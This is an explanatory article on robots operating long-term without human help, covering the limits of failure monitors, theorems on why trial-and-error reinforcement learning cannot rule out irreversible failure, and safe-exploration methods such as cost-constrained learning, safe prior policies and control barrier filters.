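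Suppose a robot with this monitor meets 100 new situations, ten of which really defeat its policy, and relearns whenever there is an alarm. If the same rates apply, the two rules give these results on average:

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Significant changes caught | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Significant changes missed | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Needless relearnings | 25.2 | 7.2 |
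| All relearnings | 33.5 | 12.7 |

Under both rules, more than half of the relearnings are needless, because harmless changes greatly outnumber significant ones.

Which rule is better depends on how dangerous it is to relearn and how dangerous it is to carry on with a defeated policy. If each relearning carries a 0.2% risk of irreversible failure, the more sensitive rule's 20.8 extra relearnings add about 4 percentage points of risk. In return, the robot misses 2.8 fewer significant changes. That is worthwhile if carrying on with a defeated policy is more than about 1.5% likely to end in irreversible failure. If relearning were ten times as dangerous, the break-even point would be 15%. A drone on the verge of instability might still be better off relearning, whereas a robot arm that has started to drop soft toys should keep its current policy until somebody can help.

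The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate it:

share of genuine alarms = (failure rate × detection rate) ÷ (failure rate × detection rate + success rate × false-alarm rate)

In their largest simulated dataset, more than half of all runs failed. At the 20% setting, about 81% of the alarms on unfamiliar tasks were genuine. A robot reliable enough to leave alone for months should fail far less often. If it failed on 1% of attempts and had the same 15.5% rate of false alarms, at most 6% of its alarms would be genuine, even if the monitor eventually caught every failure.

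One alarm is therefore a poor reason to relearn. Even a correct alarm may concern a temporary problem. *FailureSpot* (2026), which presents another monitor, labels a recovery time for runs in which the robot went wrong but then completed the task. A single failure also doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is no longer good enough, since even a good policy fails occasionally.

A robot can get much better evidence by counting failures over several attempts. Suppose the parcel robot normally fails on 1% of trips, but a change raises this to 20%. The table shows how likely different rules are to trigger relearning, assuming trips are independent.

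| Rule for relearning | If nothing has changed | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 trips | 9.6% | 89% |
| 2 failures in 10 trips | 0.4% | 62% |
| 3 failures in 20 trips | 0.1% | 79% |

Waiting for three failures in twenty trips is better on both counts than waiting for two in ten. However, the robot then makes twenty trips with a policy that fails one time in five, so it should expect about four failures before it acts. This is acceptable when a failure means a late parcel. If a failure could leave the robot stuck for good, it has to rely on less certain warnings instead of waiting for failures.

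### When a warning comes too late

An alarm can correctly detect a failure but come too late to be useful. Liu and colleagues compared the times of alarms with the approximate start of each failure, as labelled by a vision-language model. With OpenVLA, four of the six monitors they tested raised the alarm, on average, after the failure had begun. One of them, FIPER, caught about 51 of the 75 failures, but its alarms came almost half a run late. ReAP's alarms came early, by about 8% of the run.

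With a different policy, π0, six of nine monitors were late on average. Sentinel's plan-consistency check was one of the three that gave early warnings, but it raised so many false alarms that its balanced accuracy was only 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 50%. A monitor that works well on one policy and task may need to be evaluated again on another.

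Warnings come late for several reasons. Many monitors look for visible signs of trouble, and a gripper may look normal until it closes on empty air. Evidence also takes time to build up. Sentinel adds up inconsistencies over a run, and in the test with unfamiliar boxes its alarm came, on average, 14 seconds into a task with a 24-second limit. GPT-4o took another 14 seconds on average to answer each query, which is tolerable when a robot has stalled but not when it is about to hit something. Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

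How early a warning has to come depends on the response. A robot arm can stop almost at once. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated software that paused the policy after an alarm, nudged the gripper towards the right place, then let the policy resume and complete the task. They did not measure how often this works. When Liu and colleagues ran ReAP on a real robot, they recorded the alarms without acting on them. There is good evidence that monitors can predict some failures, but much less evidence that acting on the predictions prevents those failures.

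Relearning is far too slow when a robot has only seconds to react, as the helicopter Ingenuity did. A robot therefore needs a low threshold for stopping, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, and a much higher one for relearning.

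## Why learning by trial and error cannot rule out failure

A robot that is relearning must act before it has a policy that works. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review, treats this danger as part of reinforcement learning, because the algorithm "must select inputs with unpredictable consequences in order to learn about them". This is the third premise of the argument against relying on reinforcement learning alone. Researchers have proved several theorems about what follows from it, but these depend on conditions that many robots do not meet.

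### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a storm has washed out the parcel robot's paved path, leaving two routes it has never tried. One is a firm track, and the other ends in a bog that the robot could never leave. Both look the same to its sensors, so it can find out which is which only by driving down one of them. If it picks the bog, it will already be stuck when it finds out.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In its version, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

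No learning method can guarantee that the robot will avoid the bog. If a method picks the left-hand way with probability *q*, it does so whether the bog is on the left or the right, because the robot has the same information in both cases. Its chance of getting stuck is therefore *q* if the bog is on the left and 1 − *q* if it is on the right, and at least one of these is 50% or more. A better algorithm would not help, because the robot has no data for it to use. On a mission with ten such choices, a robot that guessed each time would have about a 0.1% chance of getting through them all.

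A robot looking for a track across boggy ground could avoid the bog by staying put, but then it would never find the track. An untried action might be excellent or ruinous, so a learner can't guarantee high reward if it ignores the action, or safety if it tries it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly, so they let their agent consult a mentor.

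In practice, most dangerous actions cause harm only some of the time, so a learner can often take one and survive.

### How much damage it takes to find the dangerous actions

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied a learner with a fixed list of actions. Each action causes damage with its own fixed probability μ, which the learner does not know. The learner keeps choosing from the list and crosses off an action the first time it causes damage. Harmless actions never cause damage, so they stay on the list. Each harmful action eventually comes off it, and the theorem limits how often the learner uses harmful actions before then:

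expected uses of harmful actions ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 1/μ₃ + …

The sum has one term for each harmful action. If each use of an action has a chance μ of causing damage, the chance that it first does so on its *n*th use is μ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the average of *n* is 1/μ. For the same reason, it takes six rolls of a die on average to get the first six.

Suppose a robot with a bent gripper has three harmful ways of picking things up.

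| Chance of damage per use | Expected uses before the robot drops the action | Damage events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | at most 112 | 3 |

Castellano and colleagues argue that it is easier to find out which actions are safe than which one is best. Theorists usually measure learning by *regret*, the reward a learner loses by not making the best choices. In standard problems of this kind, total regret grows without limit, but this learner uses harmful actions only a limited number of times.

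However, the robot must suffer one damage event for each harmful action it finds, and a small μ only delays the damage. If the list also contained seven harmless grips and the robot chose evenly among whatever remained, it would need about 800 attempts to find all three harmful ones, and it would look safe for most of that time. Three scratches might be acceptable in exchange for this knowledge, but if any of the three events is fatal, the robot will not finish the list. Castellano and colleagues accept that a method without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

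Tolerating a little damage makes the search require more trials, because a single damage event is no longer enough to reject an action. Suppose designers want to reject actions that cause damage more than 10% of the time and keep those that cause it less than 5% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a good one. The limit then rises to about 146 uses for each harmful action, or about 15 damage events for an action that causes damage just over 10% of the time.

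Some robots can absorb the damage that trial and error causes. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) analyses a learner that starts with a finite budget and is ruined when the budget runs out. The chance of ruin falls exponentially as the starting budget grows, but it stays above zero for any finite budget. Bumpers and spare parts act like a larger budget, so they can make a robot much safer, but in this model they cannot remove the risk.

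### Forgetting and delayed damage

The limit of 112 uses assumes that the robot never repeats an action after it has caused damage. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning does not keep a list of actions to avoid. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a program that had mastered the video game Pong but kept attempting moves its trainers had classed as catastrophic. The probability that an ordinary version of the program would choose such a move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped the network from learning, which suggests that further training was making it forget. A robot that forgets in this way could cause the same damage several times.

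The simple version of the theorem also assumes that damage is immediate. A drone flying fast towards a wall may be intact but already unable to stop in time. Castellano and colleagues therefore extend their analysis to sequences of actions, and count an action as unsafe if it leads to a situation where no later choice can rule out damage. Their limit on the number of trials is still finite, but it grows with the longest delay before damage appears and with the number of combinations of state and action. The limit also depends on the learner being able to start from any of these combinations, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the real world.

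Delayed damage also means that a robot can't stay safe just by stopping at the last moment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires that every policy a robot uses during learning, not just the final one, keep it safe indefinitely.

A robot may not need to find every dangerous action, though. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) proved in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that a robot with an existing policy only has to rule out the dangerous actions it would otherwise choose. If the parcel robot's policy never takes it onto the lawn, the robot doesn't need to learn where the lawn is soft.

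This approach was tested on a very simple simulated hovering craft. After 20 practice runs and 196 actions, the craft had a policy that kept it safe from nearly every starting point where safety was possible, even though it still underestimated the range of safe actions by 43%. But it failed four times while learning, the last time in the fifteenth run. The approach reduces exploration, but it did not eliminate failures in this test.

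### Mistakes that a robot can undo

The hovering craft could fail four times because the simulator restarted it after each failure. Many guarantees for reinforcement learning depend on a similar assumption, called *ergodicity*, which means that the learner can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. A learner in an ergodic world can try everything without getting permanently stuck.

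Reinforcement learning algorithms that guarantee thorough exploration often assume that a system can eventually reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems do not satisfy this assumption and would break before they had explored much. A robot helicopter that has crashed can't put itself back in the air.

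Whether a robot's world is ergodic can depend on whether someone is nearby to help. If a caretaker pulls the parcel robot out of the mud within an hour, getting stuck is temporary, and guarantees that assume ergodicity may apply. If nobody comes, the same robot running the same software stays stuck, and those guarantees fail. This is a serious problem for persistent autonomy, because the robot has to manage without human help, which is often what makes the assumption true.

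A robot doesn't need full ergodicity. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, note that it can be enough for the robot to be able to leave every state and return to those where the best policy operates. A robot that has smashed a flowerpot can still deliver parcels, even though it can't restore the yard to its earlier state.

The robot also has to know the way back. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a place that certainly has a return route, which is equally likely to be either of two paths. If the wrong path is a trap, a robot that goes there faces the Heaven or Hell problem on its way home. They also consider it too restrictive to require a guaranteed return, because there is almost always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will prevent it. Their method instead lets designers choose how probable a safe return has to be.

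Traps can mislead designers even when they know all the probabilities. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point for each step. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps, but it passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. Even with that risk, this route averages about 89 points per trip, so it looks better.

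A robot that always takes the direct route runs a 1% risk of destruction on each trip, so it has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 trips. Judging each trip separately favours the direct route, but over a whole mission the safe route has more expected points in total from the 23rd trip onwards. Designers can correct the mistake by scoring the whole mission, but only if they know about the risk. A robot that has to discover the risk for itself may be destroyed in the process.

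### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that in a dangerous world, a very strong guarantee of learning well leads to disaster. Their theorem uses a standard called asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It requires some definitions:

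- An *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and with rewards between 0 and 1. It is *computable* if a program can calculate the probabilities of its responses.
- The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, scaled so that the maximum reward forever gives a value of 1.
- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available shrinks to zero with probability 1.
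- An event is *accessible* if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, each with at least some fixed probability ε of success.

The words "still available" mean that an agent can meet the standard even after a disaster. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and earns nothing afterwards meets the standard, because no later action could have earned it more.

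The theorem also relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that nothing the agent can do in its real environment brings the value close to 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself.

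The proof has two steps.

1. **The agent tries everything again and again.** Take any behaviour that the agent has endless opportunities to try, such as flying into a cliff. Suppose it does this ten times and then never again. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that the eleventh attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world it passes up a value of 1 at every opportunity, while its own value stays well below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all. The same reasoning works for any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying.
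2. **Trying everything is eventually fatal.** As long as destruction is accessible, the agent keeps trying the behaviour that can cause it. Each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, so its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. If ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about one in 22,000.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". The term makes sense for a drone, because a drone that cannot crash usually cannot fly. It makes less sense for a slow robot in a level, walled yard, which might be unable to destroy itself yet still able to deliver every parcel.

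### How far the destruction theorem applies to robots

The theorem does not directly apply to any real robot, because no program can meet its standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal across all these environments. The theorem shows that aiming for such a guarantee would be a mistake, but it does not show that existing robots are bound to fail.

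Real robots also face a much narrower range of possible worlds. The proof relies on a world where hitting a cliff for the eleventh time brings endless reward, and engineers can safely ignore that possibility. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter similarly objected that nobody needs to prepare for the laws of physics to change tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. That is plausible for an underwater robot that doesn't know which of its thrusters still work, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

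A robot may also never become optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. It has two buttons. The first always gives half a point. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment and one point every time after that, but there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes. The agent initially believes there is a 25% chance that the second button already works, and its discount factor is 0.9.

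At the start, trying the second button has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the first, so it is worth a try. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it can be 99% sure that the button will never give a reward. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stick with the first button. It therefore stops taking risks to look for a large reward, and may miss one.

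Robots can settle for less than the best in the same way, as Zhou and colleagues' simulated drone did when it stopped learning early. This avoids the endless exploration in the theorem, but it does not make the exploration before that point safe. Cohen also noted in the discussion that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes a dangerous action is harmless may try it.

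### When a robot can do nothing

The learners in these proofs cannot safely decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can. In each round, it sees a situation and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

The learner has a policy known to work in familiar situations. It measures how unfamiliar a new situation is by how far the numbers describing it are from those describing familiar ones. The reward for acting can change only at a limited rate as this distance grows, so similar situations have similar rewards. Liaw and Plaut proved two negative results about this learner.

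Acting without caution can lead to an infinite expected loss. Suppose half of all situations are at distance 1, a quarter at distance 2, an eighth at distance 4, and so on. Each group adds a half to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for acting is 1 minus the distance, a learner that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss in that round. The same is true if the learner acts with some fixed probability, or waits for a fixed number of rounds before acting.

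A real robot's possible loss is finite, limited to its own price plus whatever harm it can do to people and property. But a few very unfamiliar situations can account for most of the expected loss, even if they are rare. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action at least once, regardless of this risk.

The second result concerns a learner that never meets a familiar situation. Suppose it faces 1,000 rounds, all at distance 1,000. In one possible world, acting earns 1 point every time, and in the other, it loses 999 points every time. The table shows how far the learner falls short of the best possible total.

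| | Shortfall if acting is harmless | Shortfall if acting is disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| The learner acts at least once | 0 to 999 points | at least 999 points |
| The learner never acts | 1,000 points | 0 |

The learner can't tell the worlds apart until it acts. Even if it chooses at random whether ever to act, its expected shortfall is about 500 points in at least one of the two worlds, or half a point per round. A longer run does not reduce this average if the distance still equals the number of rounds. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option, since the learner can stay perfectly safe by never acting. But no method can guarantee that it both stays safe and learns to do well.

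Caution works when enough situations are familiar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains beyond a certain distance. Within that distance, it divides situations into small groups and acts in each until results show that acting there is harmful. If the mix of situations stays the same, its average shortfall per round approaches zero over time.

Learning this way can take a very long time. Even in favourable cases, halving the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds if two numbers describe each situation, and about 4,000 times as many if ten do. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers. The algorithm also still makes mistakes, and only limits the loss from each one. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any mistake in their model, whereas a robot that has fallen off a cliff can't recover however long its mission lasts.

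### Robots that can stop and robots that can't

The parcel robot can abstain by stopping when the yard looks strange, and it loses only the deliveries. But if the whole yard has changed, every trip is unfamiliar, and a cautious robot might never move again. It would then meet the safety condition for persistent autonomy but not the condition that it does useful work.

A drone in the air may have no such option. Hovering and landing both require a working policy, and a significant change may have left the drone without one. It would then have to act without knowing whether any of its actions are safe, as in the original Heaven or Hell problem.

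Sometimes a pilot can create a safe way to stop. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter by lifting it barely off the ground and putting it straight back down, several times, before going higher. Until the pilot is more skilled, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely if switched off. A drone could relearn in the same way after a planned change, such as fitting a new arm. But a drone that loses a rotor at 50 metres has to adapt before it can descend to a height where stopping is safe.

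### Judging an action before trying it

The Heaven or Hell problem also depends on the agent being unable to tell the two actions apart. In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that some exploration can be safe because a person or machine can be unsure how good something will be but confident that it will do no lasting harm. Shah's example is trying a new food, which may taste bad but is very unlikely to be poisonous.

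The third premise of the argument against reinforcement learning has a gap. Even when a robot has to try actions with unknown outcomes, it may be uncertain only about how much reward it will get. The parcel robot can try two paved routes to find out which is faster, without any risk of getting stuck in mud. For the argument to hold, the premise must make the stronger claim that the robot is also uncertain about whether an action is safe.

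A robot can often reduce that uncertainty by comparing a new situation with ones it already knows. If its wheels slip a little at the edge of the lawn, it can infer that the wetter ground in the middle is worse. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that a robot can learn about places and actions before trying them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that tries only actions there is already good reason to consider safe and avoids places it might not be able to leave.

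Such inferences need an assumption about how quickly danger can increase. At the top of a staircase, a safe position can be a few centimetres from a disastrous one. Liaw and Plaut list their assumption that rewards change smoothly as a limitation of their work. Similarity is also an unreliable guide after a change. If the robot's tyres have worn smooth, the lawn may no longer be safe to cross, even though it looks the same as before.

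Advance training can supply some of the missing knowledge, but a learner can still fail where that training is incomplete. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a learner that starts with a separately trained safety policy and is meant to make no errors while exploring. It still made some, mainly in situations that the safety training had not covered well enough.

### What the theorems prove

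The theorems support a narrower claim than the title of Cohen and colleagues' paper might suggest. A robot can't guarantee both safety and good performance if an untried action might be ruinous, nothing the robot knows distinguishes that action from a good one, and it must choose between them to do well. If the robot also has no safe way to stop, it can't guarantee even safety. These limits come from a lack of information, so they apply to every learning method, not just reinforcement learning.

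The theorems do not show how often real robots are in this position, or how likely a robot is to fail when it relearns. A robot that has to relearn fifty times must keep its risk of failure to 0.2% each time. If each relearning takes 20,336 attempts, the number that Zhou and colleagues' drone needed, that is about one in ten million per attempt, a risk that none of the theorems rules out.

However, the robot could not establish by trial and error that its risk was so low. At 95% confidence, that would take about 30 million attempts under the new conditions without an irreversible failure, far more than the relearning itself requires. The evidence that its attempts are safe has to come mainly from other sources, such as a reliable model, a proven fallback policy or a person who already knows where the bog is.

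## Safe learning methods and the assumptions behind their guarantees

Before a robot sets out, designers can give it a policy that already works, a model of how it moves, or a rule about how much charge to keep in reserve. One objection to the argument against relying on reinforcement learning is that, with enough advance knowledge, a robot can relearn without trying anything dangerous. Researchers have proved versions of this claim for several methods, but every proof needs assumptions about the robot or its surroundings, and a significant change can make them false.

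The guarantees also differ in strength. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which a robot must satisfy at every moment, from expected constraints, which limit only the average amount of harm. Designers can generally give stronger guarantees when they know more in advance.

### Limits on expected cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a framework called a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the cost measures harm. The learner looks for the policy that earns the most within a budget *d*:

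maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *d*

This needs little advance knowledge, since designers only have to decide what counts as harm and set the budget.

Because the budget applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause failures. Suppose the parcel robot's designers give sinking into the lawn a cost of 1, everything else a cost of 0, and set a budget of 0.01 per trip. A policy that makes the robot sink on one trip in a hundred is within budget, but will probably leave it stuck before long. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as unsuitable for safety-critical robots because it permits rare catastrophic failures. A smaller budget helps, but if relearning took 1,000 attempts, keeping the total risk of irreversible failure to 0.2% would require a budget of about two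 in a million per attempt.

Many early algorithms met the budget only once training had finished. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tries to limit failures throughout training. It trains a neural network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a failure. The training deliberately inflates this estimate for actions missing from the robot's records. If the estimate for a proposed action is too high, the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate.

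The critic learns about danger only from failures, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that zero failures is impossible. Instead they proved a limit on the total. If designers tighten the permitted failure probability in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* steps, the total number of failures in *T* steps grows no faster than √*T*, because

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√*T* ≈ 2√*T*

A robot that failed as often as the bound allows, with 30 failures in its first 10,000 steps, would have failed 60 times after 40,000 steps and 300 times after a million. The failure rate keeps falling, but the bound allows the total to keep rising.

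In tests on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Quite a few failures still occurred even when the permitted probability of failure was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

That is also a problem after a significant change, when a critic that has become accurate is suddenly wrong again. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested three other constrained methods on robots that kept changing. One robot, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, lost a leg or got it back every million steps. The other was a robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button or shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The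 costs in the table are averages over five training runs, and their units differ between the two robots.

| Method | Runner: total cost | Arm: total cost | Arm: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no safety constraint) | 7,368 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 55,758 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 18,057 | 1% |

On the runner, the three constrained methods cut the cost by around 90%, but none brought it close to zero. On the arm, the method that tipped the mug least rarely completed a task. The arm results varied so much between runs and tasks that the exact ranking is unreliable.

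The runner is also an unusually easy test of safety. A runner that has just lost a leg is slow, so it rarely breaks a speed limit, and Coursey and colleagues note that poor policies are usually safe in this task. Poor policies are usually unsafe for a drone that has just lost a rotor.

### A starting policy that is already safe

A robot can avoid learning about danger from scratch if its designers give it a policy that is safe but inefficient. For the parcel robot, this could be "always take the path". The robot can then look for a better policy and return to the safe one before it gets into danger, but it is difficult to know when to return.

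*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for safe exploration. It starts with a *prior policy*, which designers obtain from a simulator or recorded data. This policy must stay within a cost budget. The robot also learns a model of how it moves. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the algorithm treats it as uncertain where their predictions disagree. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

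1. The new policy proposes an action. The software adds the cost so far in this run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, supposing that the robot takes this action and then follows the prior policy. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty.
2. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. If it reaches the budget, the prior policy acts instead.
3. After the run, the software uses the new data to improve the model.
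4. The new policy practises inside the model. A practice run ends wherever the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy is credited with a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain.

For example, suppose a small car has a cost budget of 10 and has used 4. The model predicts that taking the next action and then following the prior policy will add a cost of 3, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the car takes the action. The car then approaches an unfamiliar gap between obstacles, and the uncertainty penalty rises to 5. The total would now be 12, so the prior policy takes over. After more runs, the model's uncertainty about the gap may fall enough for the car to go through.

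Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the budget throughout and ended up earning about twice the reward it earned with the prior policy. This is good evidence that a physical robot can improve by trial and error without exceeding a stated level of harm.

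The proof relies on strong assumptions about the prior policy, which must stay within budget under every version of the robot's dynamics that the designers consider possible. From any state, the prior policy must also cause no more expected harm than the best policy would. The proof also requires that the dynamics vary smoothly, within known limits, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are right.

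SOOPER can tolerate some difference between what the designers expected and what the robot meets. In five simulated tasks, the team trained the prior policy with the wrong dynamics, and SOOPER still kept within the budget under the true dynamics, but the team had trained those prior policies to be cautious about such errors. If the race car's motor weakens a little, a cautious prior policy will probably still steer clear of the tyres. If the steering jams, handing control to the prior policy won't help, because it can't steer the car either.

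### Testing a policy on many possible models

A single model with an uncertainty penalty can make a robot too cautious. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead sample a set of complete models, each a different guess about how the robot moves. A new policy must stay within the budget on every model, with a small safety margin to spare.

Suppose the budget is 1 and there are five models of the parcel robot's grip. A policy for crossing the lawn has expected costs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.9 on them. The average, 0.9, is within the budget, but the policy fails the test because its expected cost on the fifth model is not. If the fifth model is the true one, a test of the average alone would have approved a policy that sends the robot into the mud.

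The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the truth. If each sampled model has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is. If the chance is one in a million, reaching the same 95% takes about three million samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number their proof requires can be very large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. The proof also assumes that at least one policy is safe on all the models considered possible at the start. Vignola and colleagues explain that without some such assumption, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

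The algorithm explores only as much as it needs to. It requires each new policy to pass through situations where the model's uncertainty still reaches a set amount. When no safe policy can do this, there is little left to learn and exploration stops. The final policy is close to the best that the robot can reach by a chain of safe changes from its starting policies. If a better policy can be reached only through unsafe ones, the robot never finds it.

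In two simulated balancing tasks, the algorithm stayed within the budget in every run, while a version that tested only the average model did not. The algorithm was also tested on the race car, starting from recorded drives. Here the budget limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch a tyre and still stay within it. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its first policy and stayed within the budget, while the average-only version again lost more energy in collisions. The proof does not strictly apply to the real car, because the car's model was a group of neural networks and the proof covers a different kind of statistical model.

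Both race-car algorithms learn in separate runs, each from a fresh start, and both teams name learning without resets as future work. Vignola and colleagues describe the resets as manual and difficult in practice. Each reset is an intervention under Zhou's definition of persistent autonomy.

A long record can also mislead the robot after a change. As data accumulate, the sampling algorithm fits its models to everything the robot has experienced, so the models become more alike. This lets the robot become bolder in a stable world. But if a motor then loses a third of its power, a year of data from the healthy motor may have removed every model that resembles the weakened motor, and the remaining models would agree on wrong predictions.

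### Safety filters

Designers can aim for a hard constraint if they have a good enough model. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action against the model and replaces unsafe ones. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys a widely used way to build one.

The designers first write down a margin *h*, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

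d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The left side is the margin's rate of change. On the right, α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

Suppose the parcel robot works near the edge of a loading dock, *h* is its distance from the edge, and α(*h*) is 0.5 × *h* per second. The robot can approach the edge at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second at one metre, the filter substitutes 0.5, the closest allowed speed. If the robot starts four metres away and always approaches at the highest allowed speed, its distance from the edge after *t* seconds is 4 × e^(−0.5*t*) metres, so it never reaches the edge.

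This example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real robot's margin has to include its stopping distance, which is its speed squared divided by twice its braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs half a metre to stop on dry concrete, where it decelerates at 4 metres per second squared, and 4 metres on ice, where it decelerates at 0.5. A filter that used the concrete figure on ice would let the robot slide off the dock.

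Finding the right margin can be hard even for a simple machine. Ames and colleagues describe a filter meant to keep the tilt of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over unless its motors balance it, within 15 degrees. Checking the tilt alone was not enough, because the motors have limited power and cannot always stop a fall that has begun. The researchers worked out which combinations of speed, tilt and rate of tilting were recoverable, using a grid of about 420,000 points. When somebody kicked the Segway, it stayed upright with the filter and fell over without it. The barrier condition also gives some tolerance for small errors, because it pushes a robot back into the safe region if the robot strays slightly outside.

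Oh and colleagues proved that a robot stays safe throughout learning if it starts in the safe region and has a perfect filter, one that blocks exactly those actions that would take it out of that region. This holds for any series of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces. With the filter in place, a standard algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary problem will also find the best safe policy.

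Two safety filters were tested on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five repetitions of two tasks, and performed at least as well as cars trained without a filter. The second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in unfiltered learning.

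The first kind of filter needs a reliable forecast, which is easy to get when the world is a simulation. The proof also assumes that the dynamics never change. Oh and colleagues state that designers can reuse a filter for any number of policies as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

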